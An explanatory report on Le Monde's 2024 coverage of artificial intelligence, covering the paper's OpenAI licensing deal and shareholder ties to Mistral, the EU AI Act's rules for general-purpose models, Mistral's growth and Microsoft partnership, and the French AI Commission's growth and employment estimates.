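# Le Monde's coverage of AI in 2024: the AI Act, Mistral, the French AI Commission, the Paris summit and Hinton's Nobel Prize

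## Le Monde and its own stake in AI in 2024

Le Monde is a French national daily newspaper based in Paris. Hubert Beuve-Méry founded it in December 1944, and it has published an English edition online since 2022. In 2024, its eightieth year, it had more than 600,000 subscribers, well ahead of France's other general-interest dailies. That year it covered five connected stories about artificial intelligence: the European Union's new AI law, the rise of the Paris start-up Mistral, an expert commission's report to the French government, preparations for an international summit in Paris, and the Nobel Prize in Physics for Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who warns that AI may escape human control.

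Three disputes ran through these stories. Companies and lawmakers disagreed over whether the law should bind the makers of general AI models. French experts and politicians argued over whether the country had more to fear from AI or from falling behind in it. The third dispute was over whether loss of control, the possibility that AI systems more capable than people act against human wishes and nobody can stop them, belonged on the political agenda at all. Le Monde had its own interests in the industry while it covered these disputes. It licensed its articles to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one of its shareholders had invested in Mistral.

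The main dates are these:

- 26 February 2024: Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that could make it less reliant on OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024). Three French researchers had founded Mistral less than a year before.
- 13 March 2024: the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to risk. It entered into force on 1 August.
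- 13 March 2024: the French AI Commission, which the government had set up in September 2023 under Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, delivered its report.
- 8 October 2024: Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, together with John Hopfield.
- 10 and 11 February 2025: Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, which France had spent much of 2024 preparing.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Some developers publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. Such models are called open-weight or, more loosely, open source. An op-ed (in French, a *tribune*) is an opinion article by outside authors and does not represent the newspaper's own view.

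### 13 March 2024

Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, and its director, Jérôme Fenoglio, announced an agreement with OpenAI on the same day as the parliamentary vote on the AI Act and the French AI Commission's report. *De l’internet à l’IA, bis repetita entre médias et géants du numérique?* (Papaevangelou, Rebillard and Smyrnaios, 2024) gives the date of the agreement and reports that six months later no other French publisher had such a deal, although the publishers' national associations had asked OpenAI for one.

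OpenAI became a paying partner of Le Monde on the day the European Parliament voted for the AI Act, which regulates companies like OpenAI. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models, among other duties, to respect publishers' refusal to let AI companies train on their work. The French AI Commission wanted France to build up its own AI industry, but Le Monde had just signed with the American market leader.

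Nothing suggests that anyone timed the announcement of OpenAI's deal with Le Monde to coincide with the votes in Strasbourg. OpenAI announced the deal alongside one with Prisa Media, the Spanish publisher of El País, so the date probably reflects the company's own timetable.

### What the agreement allows

Dreyfus and Fenoglio described the terms to their readers in some detail but did not give the price. During the multi-year agreement, OpenAI may train its models on the paper's articles and draw on them when ChatGPT answers a question. Those answers come with Le Monde's logo, a link and the titles of the articles used. The agreement excludes photographs and anything that news agencies supply.

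A link may bring a reader to Le Monde's site, and possibly a subscription, but training does not send readers there. Training may also be impossible to reverse. Papaevangelou and colleagues recount a case in which Google told France's competition authority that it could not remove a website's contribution from a model it had already trained. If the same holds for OpenAI's models, Le Monde's contribution will remain in them after the contract ends.

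In return, according to the announcement, the paper gains "a significant source of additional, multi-year revenue". Part of this money is payment for neighbouring rights, which entitle press publishers to payment when online platforms reuse their articles. A European directive created these rights in 2019, and France wrote them into its own law. The newsroom was to get an "appropriate and equitable" share of the neighbouring-rights payment, as the law requires. Le Monde's teams may also build tools with OpenAI's technology and hold regular talks with the company about its products.

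The value of Le Monde's AI contracts remains secret. *A Battle over Donations in French Journalism* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), describes them as confidential. CJR relayed a report that OpenAI's deal with the German publisher Axel Springer was worth more than ten million dollars a year. Le Monde's may well be smaller. But the group made a profit before tax of only 10.6 million euros in 2024, on revenues of 309.5 million, so a few million a year from OpenAI would matter a good deal to its profit, even though it would add little to revenue.

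According to the announcement, Le Monde had prepared for the deal by barring AI companies in 2023 from training on its site without permission, as several other publishers did, and by adding an appendix on AI to its ethics charter. The appendix bars journalists from using generative AI to create editorial content from nothing and rules out replacing the editorial staff with it, but allows it to assist them under strict conditions. For the English edition, for example, DeepL produces a first translation of articles that journalists have written in French, professional translators review it, and English-speaking journalists edit and publish it. The paper's links to the industry went slightly beyond the two that attracted attention, since it also had an agreement for audio versions of its articles with Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI and, since the end of February, a partner of Mistral.

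Le Monde promised that the agreement would "in no way hinder our journalists' freedom" to investigate the AI sector, and OpenAI in particular. It also promised to step up its reporting and investigation in the field over the following months. Readers can check the second promise by counting articles and reporters, but the first is much harder to check from outside because an article that an editor quietly drops leaves no trace.

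### Later deals, and the argument over them

By the spring of 2026 Le Monde had added two partners. *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026) lists a May 2025 deal with the answer engine Perplexity, which may use the articles in answers but not for training, and a December 2025 deal with Meta, whose assistant may use them in real time with links. The Perplexity contract also lets the paper develop AI products with the start-up's technology, according to The Star's *France's Le Monde enters into content partnership with AI startup Perplexity* (2025). Staff journalists now receive 25% of the revenue from the three deals as a yearly bonus, so those who report on OpenAI and Meta have a small personal income from both.

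Dreyfus sees no drawbacks so far. He told Brooker that articles shown in ChatGPT turn readers into subscribers 20 times more often than the same articles on Facebook, and 50 times more often than on Google Discover. The Irish Times' *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026) reports his statement in November 2026 that ChatGPT had boosted the subscriber count 13 times more than Google searches. All three figures come from Dreyfus, who is selling the product they describe. The first two are also rates, so they could still mean few new subscribers if ChatGPT brings few visitors.

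The better argument for signing is that AI companies were using the articles anyway. In March 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence (2024), the French competition authority, found that Google had failed to tell publishers and news agencies that its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, used their content. Google gave publishers no way to refuse until September 2023, after the training, and some feared that refusing would lower their ranking in ordinary search results. The authority fined Google 250 million euros, mostly under the law on neighbouring rights. A contract with a price, a link and an end date looks like an improvement on that. Dreyfus and Fenoglio added that a first agreement would make it harder for other AI companies to refuse to negotiate and would benefit the whole profession.

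Papaevangelou and colleagues doubted this last point. For twenty years, they argue, platforms have favoured a few strategically useful publishers and left the rest with little. They cite a 2021 disclosure about neighbouring rights, which showed that Google paid the Le Monde group 1.5 million euros a year and a local paper, La Voix de la Haute-Marne, 12,500. They concede that AI might shift the balance somewhat, because answer engines need archives and recent news that are now behind paywalls, and publishers who hold such material can bargain. But only a handful can do so, so the gap within the press would widen and its diversity would suffer.

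Small independent outlets also worry about depending on the platforms. Dreyfus responded in CJR by asking whether refusing the contracts would make him any less fragile. He also thinks the publishers' trade association knows how to lobby ministers but not how to negotiate with technology companies, which is why Le Monde acts alone. Other papers, led by the New York Times, have refused such contracts and gone to court.

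Later events partly supported both sides. Le Monde remained the only French newspaper with an OpenAI contract until 16 November 2026, when the media division of the luxury group LVMH, owner of Le Parisien and Les Echos, signed one, as Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026) reports. Le Figaro followed two days later. Other publishers did therefore follow Le Monde's precedent, after more than two and a half years, and those that profited were large groups, as the academics had predicted. The terms may have become more favourable to publishers, since OpenAI's announcement of the Figaro deal covers summaries, excerpts and archive articles, with links, and does not mention training.

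### Xavier Niel, Mistral and the ownership of the paper

The second tie was through a shareholder, Xavier Niel, who founded the telecoms group Iliad and was one of three investors who rescued Le Monde's finances in 2010. He is also among the main private backers of French AI. In May 2024, Der Spiegel (2024) named him as one of Mistral's financiers, along with the chip maker Nvidia and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* reports that he also has a stake in another AI start-up, Poolside, put money into a supercomputer at his cloud company Scaleway, and provided 100 million of the 300 million euros that launched Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris for openly published models. He therefore had an interest in French AI policy too, because several of his ventures would benefit if the government spent more on computing power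 or argued in Brussels for lighter rules.

Niel had been withdrawing from the newspaper's ownership for some time. In April 2021 he announced that he would transfer his shares to an endowment fund for a symbolic euro. *Xavier Niel buys Czech investor Kretinsky's stake in Le Monde* (2023) reports that in September 2023 his holding company NJJ Presse bought the Czech billionaire Daniel Kretinsky's stake and irrevocably committed to passing both that stake and its own to the fund. This concentrated Niel's power for a few months. The European Commission's *Affaire M.11251* (2023) records that on 6 October his group notified the EU of a plan to take sole control of Le Monde Libre, a holding company with a stake in the paper that it had until then controlled jointly with the banker Matthieu Pigasse.

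In April 2024, the Fund for Press Independence, a non-profit with a six-member board, took over 99.9% of NJJ Presse, according to TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund*. The fund cannot transfer those shares, and its board cannot vote to sell its holding in the Le Monde group without the agreement of the representative of the "independence unit", which brings together the companies of journalists and staff. French law also bars the fund from financing the newspaper's operations, so it cannot gain influence by rescuing the paper. The paper has to support itself with its own revenue, which is one of Dreyfus's reasons for signing with AI companies.

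OJIM, a French group that monitors the press, was not impressed by the new structure. It put its chart of the structure under the heading *L'apparence de l'indépendance* (2025), "the appearance of independence". Niel did start the fund himself, but the limits on resale are real, and a shareholder who wanted to keep hold of a newspaper would hardly give up the right to sell it.

When Niel transferred his shares matters more for the coverage than how the transfer was designed. He had promised to give them up but still held them through NJJ Presse when Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership in February 2024 and when Parliament voted on the AI Act in March. The fund had them by the time Hinton won his prize in October.

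Le Monde discloses Niel's shareholding in a short formula. On 9 February 2025, ten months after the transfer, it published *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* (Piquard, 2025), on the investments that President Macron announced before the summit. The article mentions Iliad and adds in brackets that its founder is "actionnaire à titre individuel du Monde", a shareholder in Le Monde in his own name. OJIM's chart from the same month shows a holding of one share, apparently Niel's, which would explain the wording.

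The formula discloses only that Niel has a link to the newspaper. The next paragraph of the article reports that Mistral will build a data centre worth several billion euros, but does not mention Niel's investment in Mistral. An earlier paragraph names OpenAI among the companies behind the American Stargate project, but does not mention its contract with Le Monde.

### How far the ties bear on the coverage

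These interests partly conflict. OpenAI's money gives Le Monde a reason to go easy on OpenAI, while Niel has invested in a competitor. The two companies were closer on the AI Act, since both make general-purpose models and would benefit from lighter duties. But Le Monde is also a publisher that wants payment for its work, and strict rules on training data help publishers. The paper therefore had financial reasons to favour both lighter and stricter rules.

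No document shows Niel or OpenAI interfering with an article. Piquard's text, though a single article and from 2025, offers a little evidence against interference. The investments he describes include three billion euros from Iliad, yet he reports warnings that data centres may compete with transport and industry for electricity, and remarks that spending on this scale is hard to reconcile with the summit's talk of "frugal" AI.

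A proper test would compare many articles from before and after March 2024 with those of newspapers without the same ties. Le Figaro and Les Echos would be suitable comparisons for OpenAI, since neither had a contract with it until November 2026, although both have wealthy owners with interests of their own. The test would have to count op-eds separately, because their arguments are those of outside authors, who often had a stake in AI themselves, and the newspaper is responsible only for choosing to print them.

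## The AI Act and Mistral: should the law bind the makers of AI models?

On 27 November 2023, as negotiations over the AI Act neared their end, Le Monde published an op-ed by fourteen AI specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI. They wanted the law to bind the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. The French government opposed such rules, as did Mistral, a seven-month-old company whose investors included Xavier Niel.

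The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and set duties according to what an AI system was for. Software for screening job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. Models with many possible uses did not fit this scheme. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) recounts how the other institutions tried to add them. The Council, which represents the member states, brought in general-purpose systems in November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on the makers of the models themselves, then usually called foundation models. By November France, Germany and Italy were resisting those duties, and the negotiators were moving towards a voluntary code of conduct.

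### Regulating uses or regulating models

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued against regulating foundation models in a short statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He compared a foundation model to an engine or a programming language. Governments regulate how the language C is used rather than the language itself, he argued. Criminals can write malware in it, so governments ban the malware and strengthen their networks. Models work at a higher level of abstraction than C, but he saw nothing in their behaviour that called for different treatment.

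Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a co-founder of Mistral, still argues that the law should regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves, just as it forbids hitting people with hammers but does not regulate hammers. In Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the transcript of his testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, he complains that the Act treats a powerful model the same way whether it serves weather forecasters, drug researchers or people who want cat videos. He would accept very strict duties for risky applications, or for companies with enough users to shape a market.

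This argument is serious because the harm from a biased hiring tool depends on someone using it to hire, and the Act already had rules for that use. A duty on the model's maker also raises costs for all the model's harmless uses.

Bengio and colleagues were concerned first with the companies that buy foundation models. They wrote that the models are unreliable and that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work, yet a growing number of products depend on them. If the law bound only the companies that build those products, European manufacturers would be responsible for faults that they had not caused and could not repair, while the makers of the models would not be. This mattered especially for French and European industries such as aircraft and cars, whose success depends on controlling critical functions. Bengio and colleagues wanted model makers to give these buyers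 full documentation, and independent experts to test the models before launch and regularly afterwards. They considered a voluntary code too uncertain, and thought that complying with the law would help new European makers such as Mistral to win customers' trust and sell their models.

The comparison with C fails on the op-ed's main point. A C program does what a programmer wrote, and another programmer can read it to find the fault. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and a customer cannot know what went into the training or which tests the model failed unless the maker discloses it. That is a good reason to demand documentation and testing from makers, but a weaker reason to single out models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is what O objects to most.

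Mensch himself has since made the comparison harder to defend. In May 2026 he told the same inquiry that Mistral's models can find all the software vulnerabilities cited as discoveries of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He accused an American competitor of marketing fear, and concluded that France must control this technology itself. The models have this ability before any customer uses them, and their maker is best placed to measure it, even if one can call finding vulnerabilities a use because someone still has to point the model at a piece of software.

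### What the Act requires

After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, the negotiators kept binding duties for model makers but dropped much of what Parliament had wanted. The member states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). The Council gave final approval on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August, but its provisions apply in stages between February 2025 and August 2027, as Ho-Dac's *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (2024) explains. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

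Samman and de Vanssay (2024), in *Que retenir de la loi européenne sur l'Intelligence artificielle*, list four duties that hold for every general-purpose model, whatever its use. The maker must:

- keep technical documentation, which covers how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found;
- inform companies that build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limits;
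- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations. A model counts as open-source only if its licence lets anyone inspect, use, modify and distribute it, and its maker publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory even for these makers, which matters to publishers such as Le Monde.

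The Act places further duties on the makers of models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, including open-source ones. They must evaluate these models with standardised methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations, regardless of the computer's speed. Makers must notify the Commission of such a model. They can contest the presumption with substantiated arguments, Ho-Dac notes, while the Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk on other criteria.

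So the fourteen specialists got a binding law instead of a voluntary code, but no general requirement of independent testing. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, considered the outcome a major victory for the large technology companies, because the negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. The remaining obligations for models below the threshold are largely paperwork.

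### How close Mistral was to the threshold

"In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us", Mensch told Le Monde in early 2024, in Corporate Europe Observatory's translation. How much there was to manage depended on whether Mistral's best model, Mistral Large, came under the rules for systemic risk. Mistral had not published the amount of computing, but Mensch gave a clue two days after the model's launch on 26 February. "1.5k H100s only got us this far", he wrote on X, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024) reports. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip. It can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second on paper and perhaps 4×10^14 useful ones in a real training run. This gives an estimate:

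1,500 chips × 4×10^14 FLOP per second = 6×10^17 FLOP per second

10^25 FLOP ÷ 6×10^17 FLOP per second ≈ 1.7×10^7 seconds, or some 190 days

With a useful rate of 3×10^14 or 5×10^14, the answer would be about 260 or 150 days.

Mistral was ten months old when it launched Mistral Large. To reach the threshold by then, it would have had to start training in mid-August 2023 and use every chip on this one model without a break, but it also trained and released two open models in that period. On these numbers, Mistral Large probably fell short. However, the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, and marks the figure as low-precision. Nobody outside the company can say whether the model passed the threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory was too confident when it wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, since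 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* also named Google's Gemini Ultra as a likely case.

If Mistral Large was below the threshold, Mensch's remark is easy to believe. Mistral would have had to meet all four basic duties, because the open-source exemption did not cover its closed model. Mensch objected to at least one possible consequence, saying that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. If the model was above the threshold, Mistral would also have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, or persuade the Commission that there were none.

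Mistral was never going to stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for long. Twice as many chips would reach it in just over three months. In 2026 Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral often installs clusters of 40 megawatts and that a chip needs about two kilowatts, so each cluster would hold about 20,000 chips. Even at the speed of an H100, those chips would pass the threshold in about two weeks.

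He still found the rules bearable. Mistral employs five of its roughly 1,000 staff to comply with the AI Act, data protection and copyright law together, which he called "jouable" (doable), if tiresome. His 2024 remark has therefore held up well for his own company. He now complains that the rules scare newcomers into leaving for the United States. Five compliance staff would have been a lot for Mistral during the negotiations, when it had 22 employees.

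O told the inquiry that the compute rule in particular was no problem for Mistral but hard on small firms. The claim about small firms is doubtful for 2024. The training run in the estimate above takes about seven million chip-hours, which would cost 14 to 21 million dollars at an assumed rent of two to three dollars an hour. A company that can spend that much on one model can also pay a few lawyers to handle compliance. O's point gets stronger as computing gets cheaper and more models cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold, by the start of 2027.

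### The Microsoft deal

Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft on the day it launched Mistral Large. Mistral would train and run models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft would sell Mistral's premium models to Azure customers. The two companies would also explore models for particular clients, including public administrations in Europe. A Microsoft spokesperson first told Reuters that the company had invested without taking a stake. Within days, Microsoft clarified that its 15 million euros would convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round (Coulter, 2024, *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*). At Mistral's valuation of about two billion euros, the investment would have bought less than one per cent of the company.

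The model surprised people as much as the investor did. Mistral had made its name with open-weight models, but customers could get Mistral Large only through Azure or Mistral's own paid platform. According to *La spectaculaire volte-face de Mistral AI*, in the newsletter cafetech, Mistral had said in September 2023 that open models were the only way to create a credible alternative to the emerging oligopoly. On launch day, a sentence about its commitment to open models disappeared from Mistral's website.

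Mensch defended the change in an interview with Le Monde, quoted in Davies's *France's Mistral AI releases ChatGPT rival and partners with Microsoft*. He said open models had been a way to distribute the technology widely and create demand, and that Mistral had planned from the outset to sell its most powerful ones. According to AFP's *French startup Mistral AI vows to maintain open source*, sales would pay for research, and Mistral would "continue to work on both tracks". His defence was partly fair, because Mistral had said in November 2023 that some models would be commercial. But cafetech found that announcement timid and saw no sign that the change would come so soon.

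Large companies are slow to approve a new software supplier but can quickly buy a product through a cloud service they already use. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that Azure brought Mistral roughly 1,000 customers almost at once. Access to these customers was probably worth far more to the company than the 15 million euros.

### Did Mistral lobby for Microsoft?

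Mistral and the French government had argued that strict rules would crush Europe's start-ups before they could compete with the Americans. The day after Mistral and Microsoft announced their partnership, some members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the Act, told Reuters that the talk of European champions seemed to have been "a front for an American-influenced big tech lobby". Green members asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had broken the rules on lobbying transparency. The Commission was also looking at the partnership as part of a wider competition review of generative AI, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft's tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024).

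A French finance ministry official replied that the government had learned of the partnership only on the day it was announced, and called it great news. Mensch described the deal as a reselling agreement and insisted that Mistral remained an independent European company.

Much of the suspicion came from O's role. He was secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. Social Europe reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put him in charge of relations with the EU. He also helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, after he left office France's ethics authority barred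 him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. The group says he reportedly gained 23 million euros from his Mistral shares.

Such access could have quick results. Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, another French AI start-up, attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. He wrote afterwards that he had been able to say something one week and see Macron make an announcement based on it the next.

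In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work", which helped critics estimate when they began. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, pointed out that Mistral was lobbying against the draft at the same time. If the talks took two months, they began in late December 2023, after the main agreement on the Act but before the member states endorsed it; if they took three, they began in the week of the op-ed, when the fight over model makers was most intense.

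Mistral was presenting itself as Europe's alternative to the American companies while negotiating with one of them, and lawmakers did not know. This does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral's campaign had begun months earlier, and as a young company making models, it had its own reasons to want few rules for them. Corporate Europe Observatory cites Bertuzzi's report that, according to many people involved in the talks, the large companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. This could have happened without any arrangement between Mistral and Microsoft, since Microsoft had nothing to gain by repeating what a more sympathetic company was already saying.

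The sworn hearings of 2026 could have settled the matter, but no member of the inquiry asked Mensch or O about the 2024 deal. They did ask O whether his view of the Act had changed when he moved from government to Mistral, and he answered that it had not changed by one iota. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying in 2022, while in office, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation". The two statements are compatible if he meant regulating the uses of AI, which he still supports.

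His account of how the model rules arose is less reliable. He said that the Commission decided to regulate large models after a March 2023 open letter, associated with Elon Musk, on the risks of AI, and that the provisions he objected to were added in September 2023. But the Council had brought general-purpose systems into the text in 2022, and Parliament had voted for duties on model makers in June 2023, although the compute threshold did come later. He also told the inquiry that makers of models above the threshold need authorisation, when the Act requires only notification. When asked, he could not remember which articles caused difficulty.

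### Mistral's growth and the delay of 2026

In June 2024 Mistral raised 468 million euros in equity and 132 million in debt, at a valuation of 5.8 billion euros. Microsoft's 15 million was due to convert into shares in this round, and would have bought about 0.25% of the company at that valuation. By May 2026 the valuation was 12 billion, and Mensch told the inquiry that venture capital firms, mostly American, held less than 30% of the company. In September 2026 Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a further three billion euros, in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than 21 billion.

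Microsoft's partnership with Mistral is now much larger. In 2024 Mistral needed Microsoft's computers, but TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft invests billions in European AI expansion of Mistral* (2026) reports a July 2026 agreement that will let Azure customers use Mistral's data centres in France.

Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, told O that the Act had evidently not kept Mistral from growing. O replied that Mistral was founded before the Act, and that the better question was whether anyone could found it today. He is right that one success is weak evidence about companies that never started. But neither he nor Mensch named a company that the model rules had stopped, and Mensch's main complaint about European regulation was that each country has its own labour law, taxes and rules on stock options, and Mistral has had to set up separate entities in about ten of them.

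When the EU relaxed the Act in July 2026, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponed duties are rules on uses, which Mensch and O had always wanted, while the duties on model makers had already applied for almost a year. O told the inquiry in May that he regretted the coming delay, especially where it affected children. His new company sells educational AI to parents, and he thought it normal for the strict rules to apply to it.

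## The French AI Commission: was the greater danger AI or falling behind?

Mensch and O, who took part in the fight over the AI Act, also worked on French AI strategy as members of the French AI Commission. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up the Commission to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", so the government had largely decided before the first meeting that falling behind was the danger to avoid. Le Monde presented the Commission's plan on 13 March 2024 under a headline that quoted one of the chairs, Philippe Aghion, on France being "at the cutting edge", though the Commission was more pessimistic about France's position.

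Aghion, an economist of innovation, later shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. His co-chair, Anne Bouverot, headed the board of the École normale supérieure and later became Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. The other thirteen members included Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, Joëlle Barral of Google, the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier and several public researchers. The commission met on Fridays at the Collège de France, heard some 600 people and consulted about 7,000 more through a government app.

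### The case for hurrying

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the English version of *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, opens by rejecting both great pessimism and great optimism. The commission expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic rise in growth. It thought AI would make France richer only if companies, schools and public services adopted it and reorganised themselves around it.

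They thought the country was badly placed to do this. The United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France, and three or four times as much relative to the size of its economy. One American company held 80% of the market for designing AI chips, and three held two-thirds of the market for data centres. Only three European companies, two of them French, had models in a ranking of the 30 most accurate.

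The Commission feared that France might have hardly any AI companies of its own, and that its existing companies might lose customers to foreign competitors that used AI better. These problems need different remedies, because a country can use AI widely without making any, just as most countries use aircraft without building them.

The Commission used China as an example of what happens to countries that stay out of a technological revolution. In the middle of the 17th century, Chinese income per head was only 10% to 20% below the British or French level, but after two and a half centuries of closure to trade and new technology it was ten times lower. This is a poor guide to France in 2024, because nobody was proposing to keep AI out, and the Commission itself remarked that few countries apart from North Korea try to. The Commission argued more convincingly that if French companies and ministries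 rely on foreign systems, others decide what those systems can do, what they cost and which values they reflect.

### The growth estimate

The Commission calculated that AI could add between 250 and 420 billion euros to French GDP by 2034, about as much as all of industry produces. It reached this estimate by assuming that AI would match the gains from two earlier technologies, not by assessing what AI can do. Electricity raised productivity growth in Europe in the 1920s by the equivalent of 1.3 percentage points a year for France. Digital technology added 0.8 points in the United States around 2000.

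The members added these gains to France's expected growth of 1.35% a year and left employment unchanged. A starting GDP of about 2,700 billion euros reproduces their result:

- without AI, 2,700 × 1.0135^10 ≈ 3,090 billion euros after ten years;
- with a gain like that from digital technology, 2,700 × 1.0215^10 ≈ 3,340 billion, or 250 billion more;
- with a gain like that from electricity, 2,700 × 1.0265^10 ≈ 3,510 billion, or 420 billion more.

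The Commission's claim that growth "could double" therefore fits only the electricity case. In the other case, growth rises by about 60%. The increase is temporary in both cases, because growth returns to its old rate once every company has adopted AI. The members thought AI might raise growth permanently by speeding up research, but they considered the size of that effect impossible to estimate.

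Even the lower figure assumes that France will gain as much from AI as the United States gained from digital technology, a gain France largely missed. By the Commission's figures, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States between 2001 and 2022 but by only 14% in France. If France repeated its own record with AI, its gain would fall below the bottom of the range, so the estimate is best read as what France could gain if it does well.

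Aghion put the gain at around 1% a year for ten years when he and Bouverot appeared before OPECST, Parliament's office for science and technology, on 26 March. In the transcript, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), he also warns that dominant companies could prevent it. He argued that America's digital boom gave way to stagnation once a few giants had grown large enough to keep new companies out of their markets. With AI, he said, those giants are there from the start, so he wanted competition policy to change too.

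### Five per cent of jobs

The reassuring figure on employment was that AI could directly replace just 5% of jobs in a country like France. This matches a 2023 study in which the International Labour Organization scored the tasks in each occupation by how likely AI was to take them over. It counted an occupation as replaceable if AI could do a large share of its tasks, as with office clerks. These occupations held 5.1% of jobs, while another 13.4% were in occupations where AI could do only a few tasks, freeing time for the rest. France has around 30 million people in work, so 5% would be 1.5 million jobs, but the Commission expected new jobs to make up for the loss.

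The Commission also cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study that used a fairly similar method and found 60% of jobs highly exposed to AI, about half of them with high potential for automation. That half amounts to about 30% of all jobs, six times the 5% figure. The Commission acknowledged that the IMF's numbers were higher, but put only the 5% figure at the head of its chapter and did not explain why.

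The Commission also produced new evidence, using a survey by Insee, the national statistics office, to compare 321 French companies that had adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that had not. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, then grew faster among the adopters. But companies that used AI for administration or marketing reduced their middle-ranking administrative and commercial staff. The Commission also pointed out that the adopters may have grown by taking customers from rivals, which then shed workers.

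The data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so the members had little evidence on generative AI. In one American company, customer service staff with an AI assistant became more productive and less likely to quit, which the Commission took as a sign of a positive effect on employment. But lower turnover does not show that the employer needs more staff. Another study found that American freelancers on an online platform had less work and lower incomes after ChatGPT's launch. The evidence justified doubting forecasts of mass unemployment, but it was too thin for confidence about what generative AI would do. Parliament was still asking whether the effects could be anticipated two years later. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62*, from the 2025-26 session, covers a round table with Simon Bunel, one of the Commission's rapporteurs, under a title that ends "peut-on anticiper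 ?" (can one anticipate?).

### The plan and its price

The Commission made 25 recommendations and asked for five billion euros of public money a year for five years. Aghion told OPECST that France had put about three billion into AI over eight years, so this meant spending roughly 13 times as much each year. He called the sum realistic, arguing that it came to 0.3% of public spending, which was due to rise by more than 200 billion euros over the five years anyway, and that the growth it brought would help repay the public debt. The debt argument depends on the estimate above, and on France getting the gains it missed last time.

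The main proposals were these:

- A "France & AI" fund of ten billion euros would invest in AI companies and help others adopt the technology. Aghion wanted three billion from the state and seven from private sources, mainly large companies, because France lacks the pension funds that invest in American start-ups.
- To get more computing power, Europe would place a joint order, the state would guarantee some of the demand for new computing centres, and companies would receive a tax credit for AI research that rented capacity in France.
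- A national training plan would run from nursery school to retirement, with public debates in "AI cafés" and mixed degrees such as law and AI.
- Researchers would no longer need some of the prior authorisations for using health data. The data protection authority, the CNIL, would gain a duty to support innovation and do more of its checking afterwards.
- An "AI exception" would spare public researchers much of their paperwork, raise their pay and make it easier to work part-time for companies. Public resources for AI research would double.
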